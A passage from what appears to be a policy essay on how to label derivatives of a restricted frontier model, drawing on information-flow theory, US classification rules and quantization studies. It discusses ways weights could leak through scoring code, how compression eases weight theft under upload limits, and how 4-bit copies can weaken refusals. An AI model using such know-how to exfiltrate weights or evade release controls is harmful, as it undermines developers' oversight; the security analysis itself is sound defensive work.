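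Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose δ is zero, and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain transcript was in the training data. After studying the weights, the attacker can be at most 73% sure it was there if ε is 1, but up to 99.97% sure if ε is 8. Developers usually get this guarantee by capping how much each example can change the weights in a training step and then adding random noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

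The guarantee still holds after any later change to the weights, as long as nobody goes back to the data to make it. The same ε and δ therefore cover a 4-bit copy or a student model that learns only from the original model's answers. If the developer uses the data for a second private training run, the two values of ε add up. A developer that trained the support adapter with a small ε would have a mathematical argument for removing the adapter's Customer compartment, and the adapter's derivatives could inherit the lower label.

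But the guarantee covers one record at a time. If a customer appears in ten transcripts, the factor for all ten together is e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 when ε is 1. The developer can avoid this by treating each customer's transcripts as a single record, but training then needs more noise. Even so, a fact that thousands of customers mention, such as an unannounced product fault, gets almost no protection, because the model could learn it without any one customer's transcripts.

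Differential privacy also doesn't limit capabilities. If P's developer had trained it with differential privacy and it had learned just as well, a stolen copy would be just as dangerous. The guarantee covers the adapter's transcripts but not P's weights or the methods used to produce them, so the adapter would remain Restricted.

### Who: owners and attackers

In the decentralized label model, the owners of data decide who may see it. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) gives each owner a list of permitted readers and puts every owner's list in the data's label. Only readers on all the lists may see the data. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result keeps every owner from both, and an owner of both pieces keeps only the readers on both of its lists. Owners can add readers to their own lists but not to anyone else's, so nobody new can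 see the data until all of its owners agree.

The support adapter could have the label

{Model: Model, Deploy; Support: Support, Deploy}.

Here the model team and the support team are the owners, and only the deployment team is on both lists. If the company later publishes P, the model team can open its list to everyone. The transcripts behind the adapter would still be safe, because only the support team can change the support team's list.

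Myers and Liskov's main example is a medical study. A small program that acts for the patients removes names from their records and gives the researchers control of the rest. The researchers then use another organisation's statistics package, which has its own secret database. The results initially carry both the researchers' and the package owner's restrictions, so the owner has to lift its own before the researchers can read the results. The researchers can then publish them. The patients have to trust the program that removes the names, but not the statistics package.

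This scheme works well with a few owners, but a model trained on documents from thousands of owners would need permission from all of them. It also doesn't control how much an owner releases. Li and Zdancewic complain that trusted code can downgrade its own data arbitrarily, after which nobody can reason about the effects.

An attacker might also influence a release without having permission to make one. Robust declassification, proposed by Zdancewic and Myers, requires that an attacker who can change part of the system learn no more than one who only watches. A program that publishes P's exam scores meets this requirement if trusted staff choose the questions and write the scoring code, but not if the requester supplies the scoring code, because the requester could write code whose "score" contains a few of P's weights and then ask for the next few.

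Sabelfeld and Sands note that robustness allows any leak that the attacker cannot affect. A program that posts all of P's weights online every midnight is robust if the attacker cannot affect it, so the developer also needs a limit on what can be released. Robustness also doesn't help if the attacker is one of the people with permission to release. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models.

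Nonmalleable information flow adds a rule about integrity. *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference* (Ren, Acay and Myers, 2025) explains that a nonmalleable system may not declassify untrusted data or endorse secret data. Endorsing data means raising its integrity label, so that untrusted data is accepted as trustworthy. A sealed auction that Banerjee and Naumann discuss shows why the ban on endorsing secrets helps. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but his program sets his bid to hers plus one. If the auction accepts his bid as genuine, he beats her without learning her number. Under the ban, the auction could not accept it, because it depends on a secret.

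Ren and colleagues check programs with a single condition: data that a program declassifies must be at least as trusted as it is secret. In their example, Alice and Bob want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. The program compares the two amounts and declassifies only the result. It passes if it includes this line:

```
assume Alice = Bob for integrity
```

The line means that Alice and Bob trust each other to follow the protocol. Without it, the program fails, because the result contains both their secrets and either could have tampered with it. A dishonest Bob could run the comparison repeatedly with false amounts to narrow down Alice's amount. Two companies comparing the scores of their secret models would face the same danger.

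### Where and when

A system can also require every release to go through a single program. Under a policy called intransitive noninterference, information may flow from Restricted to the release program and from there to Public, but never directly from Restricted to Public. This policy is hard to define correctly, and Rushby cites a series of papers that each found flaws in the previous one's definition. The operating system Multics applied a simpler rule to the labels themselves. According to *Multics Design Document MDD-002*, a file's label could change only through a special privilege or by deleting the file.

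The US government calls such a release program a regrader. NIST's *regrader* entry defines one as a "trusted process explicitly authorized to re-classify and re-label data" under a defined exception to policy. Control AC-16(9) in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to change security labels "only via regrading mechanisms validated using" techniques that the organisation chooses. In its commentary, NIST stresses the need for "trustworthy regrading mechanisms" because changing a label can directly change what the system allows. NIST adds that a mechanism is easier to validate if it is "single purpose and of limited function". A script that publishes whole-number exam scores would fit that description, but a general export tool would not. CSF Tools' *AC-16* page reproduces the control and lists no standard baseline that includes it, so organisations probably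 adopt it by choice.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies similar ideas to AI agents. If an agent tries to send highly sensitive data to a recipient that lacks the right clearance, a person may be able to approve the release. The approval covers one sender, one recipient and one exact piece of data, and it works only once. The original data keeps its label. An agent cannot avoid the check by passing the data to another process it started, because messages between processes also keep their labels.

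Zhang's single-use approval partly governs when a release may happen. Sabelfeld and Sands divide rules about timing into three kinds. Some guarantee that an attacker would need an impractical amount of computation to learn the secret, some keep the probability of a leak very small, and others tie the release to an event, such as a payment or, for P's design know-how, a rival's publication of the same method.

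An event can also rule out a later release. In one of Sabelfeld and Sands's examples, a system may release either an encrypted secret or its key, but not both. P's developer could apply this rule to an encrypted backup of the weights. A regrader that judged each request separately could release both, so it has to keep a record of what it has already released.

### What if the downgrader approves everything?

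All of these mechanisms still rely on a person or program to decide which releases to allow. If every release is approved, secrets spread as freely as if the company had no labels, and the labels only add paperwork for staff. This could easily happen if lowering labels becomes routine, as Landwehr feared.

McLean showed that formal proofs do not remove this problem. Under Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem, roughly, a system that starts secure and never takes an insecure step stays secure. McLean reversed the rule on writing, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and proved a matching theorem for the reversed rule. Later, McLean (1987) described System Z, in which any request for access lowers every label to the lowest level and then succeeds. Every state of System Z meets Bell and LaPadula's definition of security, even though everyone can read everything.

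Definitions of safe declassification can fail in the same way. Sabelfeld and Sands consider a "naive release" policy, under which a program counts as secure if it leaks nothing or if it runs any declassify statement. A program could declassify something harmless, then leak everything else, and still count as secure. The policy passes three of their basic checks on such definitions but fails a fourth, non-occlusion, which requires that a declassification not hide other leaks.

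One safeguard is to require a privilege to change a label, as Multics did. This rules out System Z, where anyone's request is enough, but it doesn't stop someone with the privilege from approving every request.

A better reply is to limit what the downgrader can approve. A regrader that can publish only a whole-number score on a fixed exam could approve every request and still reveal fewer than seven bits about P. Much of the theory of declassification helps in this way, by reducing how much a careless approval reveals. It helps much less when the request is for a whole checkpoint, because a single approval releases all of it.

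For those decisions, the company has to check the reviewer as well as the mechanism. In Zhang's tests, the system completed all 33 tasks with no unauthorised actions and no wrongful refusals. But Zhang assumes the human approver can be trusted, so these results are no evidence that people approve the right requests. A developer could test this by mixing in requests that should be rejected and counting how many the reviewer approves.

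A model developer would first have to decide which requests to lower a label should fail. Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "why" to their four questions but left it out, because the reasons for a release depend on the application and are settled before any code is written. Governments leave that judgement to official declassifiers, and the developer might base it on tests of what each derivative can do.

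## How do governments label works derived from secrets?

President Franklin Roosevelt issued the first US executive order on classification in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and later presidents replaced it several times. President Obama signed the current version, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, still described that order as the source of the rules in August 2026, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

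### Original and derivative classification

Under govinfo's *EO 13526* (2010), only certain officials may decide that a piece of information is newly secret, which the order calls original classification. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. Information is Confidential if disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify information, the official must leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about which of two levels to use, the official must choose the lower one. In fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 people with original classification authority, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

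Other people with security clearances can only classify derivatively, when they summarise or quote information that is already secret. The new document takes the level of the information that went into it, as a government job aid called *Derivative Classification Training* explains. The writer copies the relevant markings, lists the sources if there are several, and adopts the latest of their declassification dates, without reconsidering whether disclosure would do harm.

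This is close to the join rule, applied to dates as well as levels, and it can leave a document with a higher label than its contents require. If an analyst draws on a Secret report due for declassification in 2035 and a Confidential one due in 2045, the new document is Secret until 2045. After 2035 it no longer contains anything Secret, but it keeps the Secret label until someone changes it.

A writer can also look up the label in a classification guide, in which an official has listed particular facts and given each a level, a reason and a declassification date. Agencies had more than 2,000 guides when Obama signed the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A guide lets an expert make a judgement once for everyone else to apply. P's developer could use one to label overheating warnings Internal and samples of P's output Restricted.

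ISOO examined nine of the guides in fiscal 2024 and found faults in eight. Two did not give a classification level for each fact, and three lacked specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. Another agency had a sound guide, but none of the employees ISOO interviewed knew about it.

### Marking each paragraph

Writers of classified documents mark each portion, usually a paragraph, with its own level, such as (U) for unclassified or (S) for Secret. The document as a whole takes the highest level of any portion. Someone who reads a Secret report but uses only its (U) paragraphs can therefore write an unclassified memo. ADEPT-50 would have labelled that memo Secret because its author had opened a Secret file.

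Portion marking avoids much label creep, but it relies on the writer to know which facts went into a memo. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, every cleared employee who writes an unclassified memo after reading secrets is a trusted subject.

When only a small part of a document is classified, the order also directs writers to put that part in a separate addendum where practicable. More people can then read the main text.

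### Facts that are secret only together

Under the US executive order on classification, an official can classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that meets the usual test for secrecy and that the separate facts do not reveal. For example, the supplier, delivery date and destination of an aircraft part may each be public, but a list of all three may reveal where the air force is building a secret plane. A document classified by compilation can be Secret even if every paragraph is marked unclassified (U). The implementing rule, 32 CFR 2001, requires such a document to explain when its parts are classified together and when they are not.

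The join rule can't produce this result, because the join of any number of Public labels is Public. Somebody has to notice the connection, which gets harder as a collection grows, because ten items have 1,013 combinations of two or more and thirty have over a billion. In a presentation about engineering models built from many linked parts, Noguchi points out that each subset a user can reach creates a new context, and that the guidance rarely specifies which contexts make a fact secret.

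Compilation is the closest official counterpart to the reason for labelling P. A frontier model may learn mostly from public text and still combine it into abilities that a reader couldn't get from any single page. But the order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's model doesn't become classified just because it is capable.

Compilation also complicates declassification. An adversary can work out secrets from pieces of information that officials declassified separately, according to Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). P's developer would run the same risk if it released exam scores, training logs and small research models one at a time, with a different reviewer for each.

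### Declassification by date or review

An official who classifies something must choose a date or event that will end its classification. The default is ten years, and the official can extend it to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless an agency has an approved exemption. Agencies also review exempted records systematically, and anyone may ask for a mandatory review of a particular document.

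An expiry date is a strong defence against label creep because it puts the burden on the people who want to keep a secret. But agencies still check old records for exempt material before the deadline, which takes a lot of work. In fiscal 2024 they reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff whose main duty was declassification, including 390 for automatic declassification and 539 for requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

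Appeals go to a panel drawn from several agencies. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals and closed 44 others without a ruling, while 34 new ones arrived. The backlog fell by 24 to about 1,200. At that rate the panel would need about 50 years to clear the backlog, though ISOO changed the appeal procedures in August 2026.

Agencies are also turning to AI. The State Department had used it to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables by June 2024. In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system, to begin within six months. Lawrence reports that if the trial succeeds, the system would become the Defense Department's single reference for original classification decisions. Wallin thinks it could reduce errors but might also misclassify information faster than people do. A careless rule is more dangerous when a trusted downgrader applies it quickly.

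### How much is overclassified?

Nearly all classification decisions apply inherited labels. The National Archives reported 39,240 original decisions and 55.2 million derivative ones for fiscal 2016, or about 1,400 derivative for each original. ISOO's *Report to the President 2004* listed 351,150 and 15.3 million, or about 44 to one.

The change in the ratio is hard to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) cautioned against reading much into the fall in original decisions. ISOO had warned in its *2000 Report to the President* (2001) that the move from paper to electronic records was making its old sampling methods obsolete. One agency that ISOO inspected in fiscal 2024 had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most were email replies and forwards. Even perfect counts of how often people pass labels on would not show how often those labels are too high.

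The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) checked 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common was a missing list of sources, and others involved wrong dates or the wrong name for the person who classified the document. This suggests that about a third of these documents had missing or incorrect information that a later reviewer would need, but it doesn't measure how many were overclassified.

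The appeals panel's decisions are better evidence that documents stay classified too long than that officials classify them too highly at the start. Of the 33 documents the panel ruled on that year, it declassified 20 in full and six in part, and kept seven entirely secret. But people appeal when they expect to win, so these documents may not be typical. Some were also decades old, including a set about Laos in 1961, and a document that was rightly Secret then may not need to be now.

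The broader claims about overclassification are judgements. In its 2024 report, ISOO called overclassification a longstanding systemic problem. An Air Force notice that Lawrence describes blamed manual methods for frequent overclassification and high error rates, and put the Defense Department's paper backlog at roughly 140 million pages. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) names overclassification as a priority but does not estimate its extent. The people making these claims know the system well and have no obvious reason to exaggerate in the same direction, so the problem is probably real, though its size is unknown.

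### The same weights in two places

In early 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory (*Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*). The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network that year. By August, the laboratory was running OpenAI's o3 on it for national security research (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). OpenAI was also selling public access to o3 at the time. The Defense Department similarly uses commercial frontier models on both classified systems and its unclassified GenAI.mil service, with different security levels for each (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

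The laboratory did not announce a classification for o3's weights. If they arrived unchanged from OpenAI, they contained nothing learned from Venado's secrets. But a drive from that machine might also contain prompts, logs or temporary files from classified work, so security staff would have to treat the whole drive as classified until someone had checked it. Two identical files can therefore have different labels for handling purposes because they are stored in different places.

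In principle, a checksum could distinguish between these two reasons. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and with a good checksum, different files almost never produce the same number. If the checksum of the copy inside the network matches that of OpenAI's original, the high label protects nothing in the weights themselves. P's developer could run the same check on Q, the published model, after storing it on a Restricted server. Any fine-tuning on secret data would change the weights, so the checksums would no longer match.

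Under Executive Order 13526, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify identical information. For example, WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, but this did not by itself make them unclassified. The label records an official decision about the information, and public access to a copy does not reverse that decision.

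### Models that learn from secrets

Most classified uses of AI so far have had models process secrets without being trained on them. A retrieval system, for instance, finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. This can keep what a model learned in training separate from what it looks up in a secure library (Fortune, 2026). The weights don't change, so each document can keep its own label and the system can check a user's clearance before fetching it.

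In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would happen in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* reports that Aalok Mehta, an AI policy expert, warned that a shared model could reveal secrets to users without the right clearance.

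Official guidance has not settled how to label a model that has absorbed classified information. A notice on AI from ISOO (2026) forbids agency staff to enter classified information into systems that connect to the internet or to other unaccredited environments. It distinguishes closed systems, which change only when someone deliberately modifies them, from open ones, which adapt to what users type. This distinction helps an agency judge whether a model might absorb a secret, but the notice has no rule for the weights of a model that already has, and it leaves agencies to update their own policies.

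The order's definition of derivative classification probably covers some of these models, since it includes "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" information that is already classified. A model that can restate a Secret report easily fits. It is less clear whether a model fits if the report only slightly improved its predictions. *Securing Sensitive AI*, by the contractor Everforth ECS, states without qualification that models trained on sensitive data inherit its classification. This cautious reading is a company's opinion, not a government rule.

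Compilation could raise the label further. A blog at Canisius University describes a hypothetical case in which a Top Secret model checks a Secret model's answers. If the checker found Top Secret information in an answer, the Secret model would become Top Secret, even if every document in its training data was only Secret. Staff would then have to take it offline and clean the machines.

### Why nobody can redact a model

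Suppose a 200-paragraph report has three Secret paragraphs. A reviewer can delete those three, read the rest and release it. If a developer trains a copy of P on the whole report, training may slightly change most of its trillion weights, and no group of weights corresponds to the three paragraphs. A reviewer therefore can't mark some weights (S) and others (U), so the whole file has to take the highest label.

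Reading the model's answers is a less complete review than reading a report, because a person can finish the report but the model can give a practically unlimited number of answers. The Mack Institute notes that a model trained on classified information can also use a secret without repeating it. For example, a model that had learned a radar's secret range might always recommend routes just outside that range but never state it, so a search for a sentence stating the range would find nothing.

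Other parts of the system for paper documents transfer better to models. A list of sources works as well for a training run as for a report, if the developer keeps one. An adapter trained on secrets and kept apart from an unchanged parent model resembles the classified addendum. The order's rule on dates would also work, but a model trained on thousands of reports would stay classified until the last report's classification expired.

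An expiry date would suit the part of P's label that protects training methods better than the part that protects dangerous knowledge. The order makes a similar distinction by setting a 50-year limit for most records that agencies exempt from the 25-year rule, but not for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

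## Should a quantized copy keep its parent's label?

The 4-bit copy is the easiest of P's four derivatives to judge, because it is made almost entirely from P. The join rule labels it Restricted. Whether a reviewer could safely choose a lower label depends on what information rounding the weights destroys.

### Rounding four weights

The simplest method works on small groups of weights. At 4 bits it takes these steps for each group:

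1. Find the weight furthest from zero and divide its size by 7. The result is the group's scale, s.
2. Divide each weight w by s and round to the nearest whole number, q, which will be between −7 and 7.
3. Store each q in four bits, and store s once for the whole group.
4. When the model runs, multiply each q by s to get an approximate weight.

Take a group of four weights, 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04. The scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10.

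| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The error is at most half the scale, or 0.05 here. With 8 bits the integers run from −127 to 127, so the error is always below 0.003. With 2 bits the only integers are −1, 0 and 1, and every weight in the group except the first becomes zero. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a common variant that spreads the integers between the group's lowest and highest weights, with scale s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1) for b bits.

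A single extreme weight can make the other weights in its group less precise. If the first weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three would all round to zero. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, explains that the difficulty of 4-bit quantization comes more from such outliers than from typical values. Developers respond by using small groups and keeping the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

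Both remedies take up space. According to *QATFactory* (2026), two common 4-bit formats use 4.25 and 4.5 bits per weight once the scales are included. *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16*, a 4-bit copy of a model that, like P, has a trillion weights, is about 75% smaller than its parent. But NVIDIA (2026) rounded only some of the layers in its 4-bit copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion weights, and that copy is only about 60% smaller. P's copy could therefore be from 500 to 800 gigabytes (GB).

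Many methods also run sample text through the model to decide how to round. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) used 128 samples from a public Wikipedia data set. If P's developer used customer transcripts instead, the join rule would add the Customer compartment to the copy's label.

### How much ability survives at 8 and 4 bits?

Quantizing a model to 8 bits usually reduces its accuracy too little to matter. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises a study by Kurtic and colleagues, who ran over 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. One 8-bit format caused no measurable loss in accuracy, and another caused a loss of 1 to 3%. Copies with 4-bit weights often did as well as the 8-bit ones.

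NVIDIA's Qwen3.8 results are especially relevant to P because the model is more than twice P's size.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 16-bit score | 4-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 92.55 | 92.58 |
| HLE | Very hard expert questions | 41.43 | 40.55 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 54.44 | 56.21 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 71.50 | 71.63 |
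| IFBench | Following instructions | 79.93 | 81.73 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Multi-step computer tasks | 76.03 | 76.40 |

The copy did slightly better on five of the six, which is probably luck. NVIDIA has an interest in good results because it sells the chips that run this format. But *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026), an independent test of a smaller Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion weights, also found that a 17 GB 4-bit copy matched the 55 GB original on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

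Quantization often makes a model slightly worse. AxionML compared a 35-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model with its 4-bit copy, and the copy scored between 0.4 and 2.5 points lower on each of 18 tests. Because every score fell, the losses are unlikely to be chance. Even so, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, fell only from 69.2 to 68.2.

Developers can reduce the loss further by rounding the weights during training. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes this method, called quantization-aware training. The program rounds the weights before each prediction, so the model's errors include any that the rounding causes. When calculating how to adjust the weights, the program treats the rounding as if it had changed nothing. Otherwise, the calculation would usually give no direction for the adjustment, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same.

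Developers now use this method for some of the largest open-weight models. Kimi (2026) applied it to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, from the start of fine-tuning. Kimi K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 92.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for GPT 5.6 Sol. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 4-bit training for the model's experts, which are blocks of weights that the model uses only a few at a time. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) does the training calculations themselves in a 4-bit format, for a model of about 20 billion weights.

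If P's developer had trained P in this way, the 4-bit file would be the product that customers use, and the 16-bit file would be a working copy. Giving the 4-bit file a lower label would protect the product less than the working copy.

### Where the losses fall

An average can hide a large loss in one area. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on inputs of at least 64,000 tokens and on tasks that need long answers. The 8-bit copies lost about 0.8% on average, but some 4-bit copies lost up to 59% on long inputs. Losses tended to be larger in languages other than English. NVIDIA's quantized copy of a newer and much larger model lost nothing on long documents, so this weakness is avoidable.

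Quantization can also reduce a model's factual knowledge. In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał tested 55 quantized copies of Qwen3.6 27B on 1,400 trivia questions. Copies with 5 or more bits did as well as the original, 3-bit copies did worse, and 2-bit copies did worse still. The copies lost the most obscure answers first. A coarse copy might therefore be less useful for a task that needs rare technical details, but a user could look many of those up.

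The number of bits alone is a poor guide to how well a quantized copy works. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but only 65.1% at 8 bits. The model and the method matter too. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations* found that 4-bit copies of one model, MiniMax M2.5, could be badly impaired, although much the same approach worked well on Qwen3.5. A rule that lowered the label at a fixed number of bits would therefore lower it for some copies that still work well and keep it for some that are badly impaired.

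### Below 4 bits

Coarser rounding lowers scores most in smaller models. Liu and colleagues found that rounding to 3 bits lowered a reasoning model's average score across five benchmarks by over 10 points when the model had 1.5 billion weights, and by about 3 when it had 32 billion. Scores fell more on harder problems. On competition mathematics, a model trained to reason through reinforcement learning lost about 15 points, while one of the same size trained on a stronger model's answers lost 10.

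Very large models can tolerate much coarser rounding. The Weekly Kaitchup tested a copy of the 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5 in which most weights were rounded to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale. The file shrank from about 800 GB to 94 GB and the error rate rose by about 18%, so a model that had answered 85% of questions correctly would answer about 82% correctly. The test used only 750 questions, but P is even larger and might do as well.

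A model does collapse if it is quantized far enough. Migdał's 2-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B scored a little lower than the original on science questions and noticeably lower on Terminal-Bench, but the 1-bit copies did no better than random guessing on the science questions.

A quantized model can score lower and still have the ability being tested. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that in up to 52% of a quantized model's failures, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) describe training a small adapter to recover some of the accuracy lost at 2 bits. A thief with a damaged copy of P could try the same repair.

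Pruning shrinks a model by removing weights instead of rounding them, and at a similar file size it may harm performance more than rounding does. *DeepSeek V4 Flash REAP152 FP4* describes two pruned versions of a model, made by removing many of its 256 experts. Both scored well below an unpruned 2-bit copy on a general knowledge test. Pruning alone doesn't change the remaining weights, so a pruned copy of P would be weaker but would still contain many of P's exact weights.

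### A smaller file is easier to steal

Quantization also reduces the protection that P gets from its size, because a smaller file takes less time to move. That protection matters most if the developer limits how much data can leave its servers, as Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* and the draft SL5 standard both suggest. At 10 megabits per second, moving P's 2 terabytes takes about 18.5 days.

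| Version of P | File size | Time at 10 megabits per second | 80 GB chips needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 2,000 GB | 18.5 days | 25 |
| 4-bit, with some layers at higher precision | 800 GB | 7.4 days | 10 |
| 4-bit throughout | 500 GB | 4.6 days | 7 |
| Mostly −1, 0 and 1, if P shrank as much as Qwen3.5 | 235 GB | 2.2 days | 3 |

The developer has a quarter as long to notice a theft of the 4-bit copy, and the thief needs far fewer chips to run it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) concludes that the risk of theft is significantly higher because weights are easy to compress. If a label reflected how closely staff should guard a file, the 4-bit copy would arguably deserve a higher one than P.

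### How much loss would justify a lower label?

A quantized copy's label should depend on whether the copy is still above the level of ability that made P Restricted, however far it has fallen below P. The arguments for a lower label are that the exact weights are gone and that very coarse copies are weaker, but neither shows that a given copy is below that level. Suppose the developer restricts any model that scores at least 50 on a test of some dangerous skill. If P scores 80, a copy would have to lose more than 37.5% of P's score to fall below 50, and no ordinary 4-bit copy of a large model loses close to that much. If P scores 51, a 2% loss is enough to put the copy just below 50.

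In the second case, the developer could hardly measure the difference. On a test with 300 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way, several times larger than the typical loss from 4-bit quantization. A copy that scores 49 could easily be as capable as one that scores 51, and a thief might recover the difference with an adapter. The copy would need to score clearly below the line before the developer lowered its label.

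A coarse copy of a strong model can still be strong compared with models other than its parent. Migdał put the 2-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B, a file of under 11 GB, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A 2-bit copy of P could be much weaker than P and still better than anything the public can download. Losses as large as those in Migdał's 1-bit copies are a more plausible reason to lower the label, although few people would want to use such a copy.

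### The label for P's 4-bit copy

The 4-bit copy should stay Restricted. Its capabilities are nearly the same as P's, and that alone is enough to keep the level.

If the developer marks each concern separately, it can remove the copy's mark for exact weights, because the copy shows only a range for each original weight. In the worked example, a stored 1 means that the original was between 0.05 and 0.15. Removing the mark changes little in practice, because a thief can still use the copy and benefit from the training the developer paid for. If the developer trained P for use at 4 bits, the mark should stay, because the rounded weights are the ones it set out to produce.

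The mark for memorised data should stay too. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) gave models the first half of passages they were known to have memorised and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word. A 4-bit copy of a model with a billion weights reproduced 72% as many passages as the 16-bit original. For models with 160 and 410 million weights, the figures were 39% and 27%. Three small models are weak evidence about one with a trillion weights, but they show that rounding can't be relied on to erase private text. Rounding can even bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove, according to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026).

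The copy also reveals as much design know-how as P does, because it has the same arrangement of layers. It may reveal slightly more, since anyone who opens the file can see which layers the developer kept at higher precision.

P's developer should decide the copy's integrity label separately, because quantization may weaken safeguards. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on 300 prompts per benchmark. After simple 4-bit rounding, the model followed instructions almost as well as before, but the share of deceptive requests it went along with rose from 43% to 54%. The share of other unsafe requests it fulfilled rose from 15% to 19%, which could be chance. With a different 4-bit method, that share fell to 11%. The developer should therefore give the copy a lower integrity label than P until somebody retests the copy's refusals.

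## Should fine-tuned models, adapters and merged models keep the label?

Quantization only removes information from P, but fine-tuning and merging also add some. A fine-tuned or merged model could therefore need a lower label than P's, the same label or a higher one.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Write W for one of a model's weight matrices, the grids of numbers that make up its layers. Full fine-tuning replaces W with

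W′ = W + ΔW,

where ΔW is the total of all the adjustments that the new training makes. ΔW has as many entries as W, but they are usually small. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) compared an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model before and after fine-tuning on about 170,000 commonsense examples. The comparison used singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each of several independent directions. The largest ones grew and the rest barely changed. This is only partial evidence that the model stayed much the same, because the directions themselves can turn without changing the singular values. But developers fine-tune precisely because the result keeps most of the abilities they have already paid for.

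Fine-tuning can also damage abilities. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) treats ΔW as a simple pattern plus random noise that builds up during training, and repairs some of the damage by filtering out the noise. The repair needs no data or further training, but needs the parent's weights. A thief with only a fine-tuned copy of P couldn't use this method, though they could train the copy further. As with quantization, a slightly lower score is a weak reason to lower the label, and a fully fine-tuned copy of P should normally stay Restricted.

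### When a derivative needs a higher label

If the developer fine-tunes P on customer transcripts, the join rule adds the Customer compartment. But the join is only a minimum label, because the rule doesn't account for public data making a model more dangerous. Fine-tuning P on published papers about a hazardous subject could produce a model with a skill that neither P nor any single paper provides, much as a compilation of unclassified facts can be secret.

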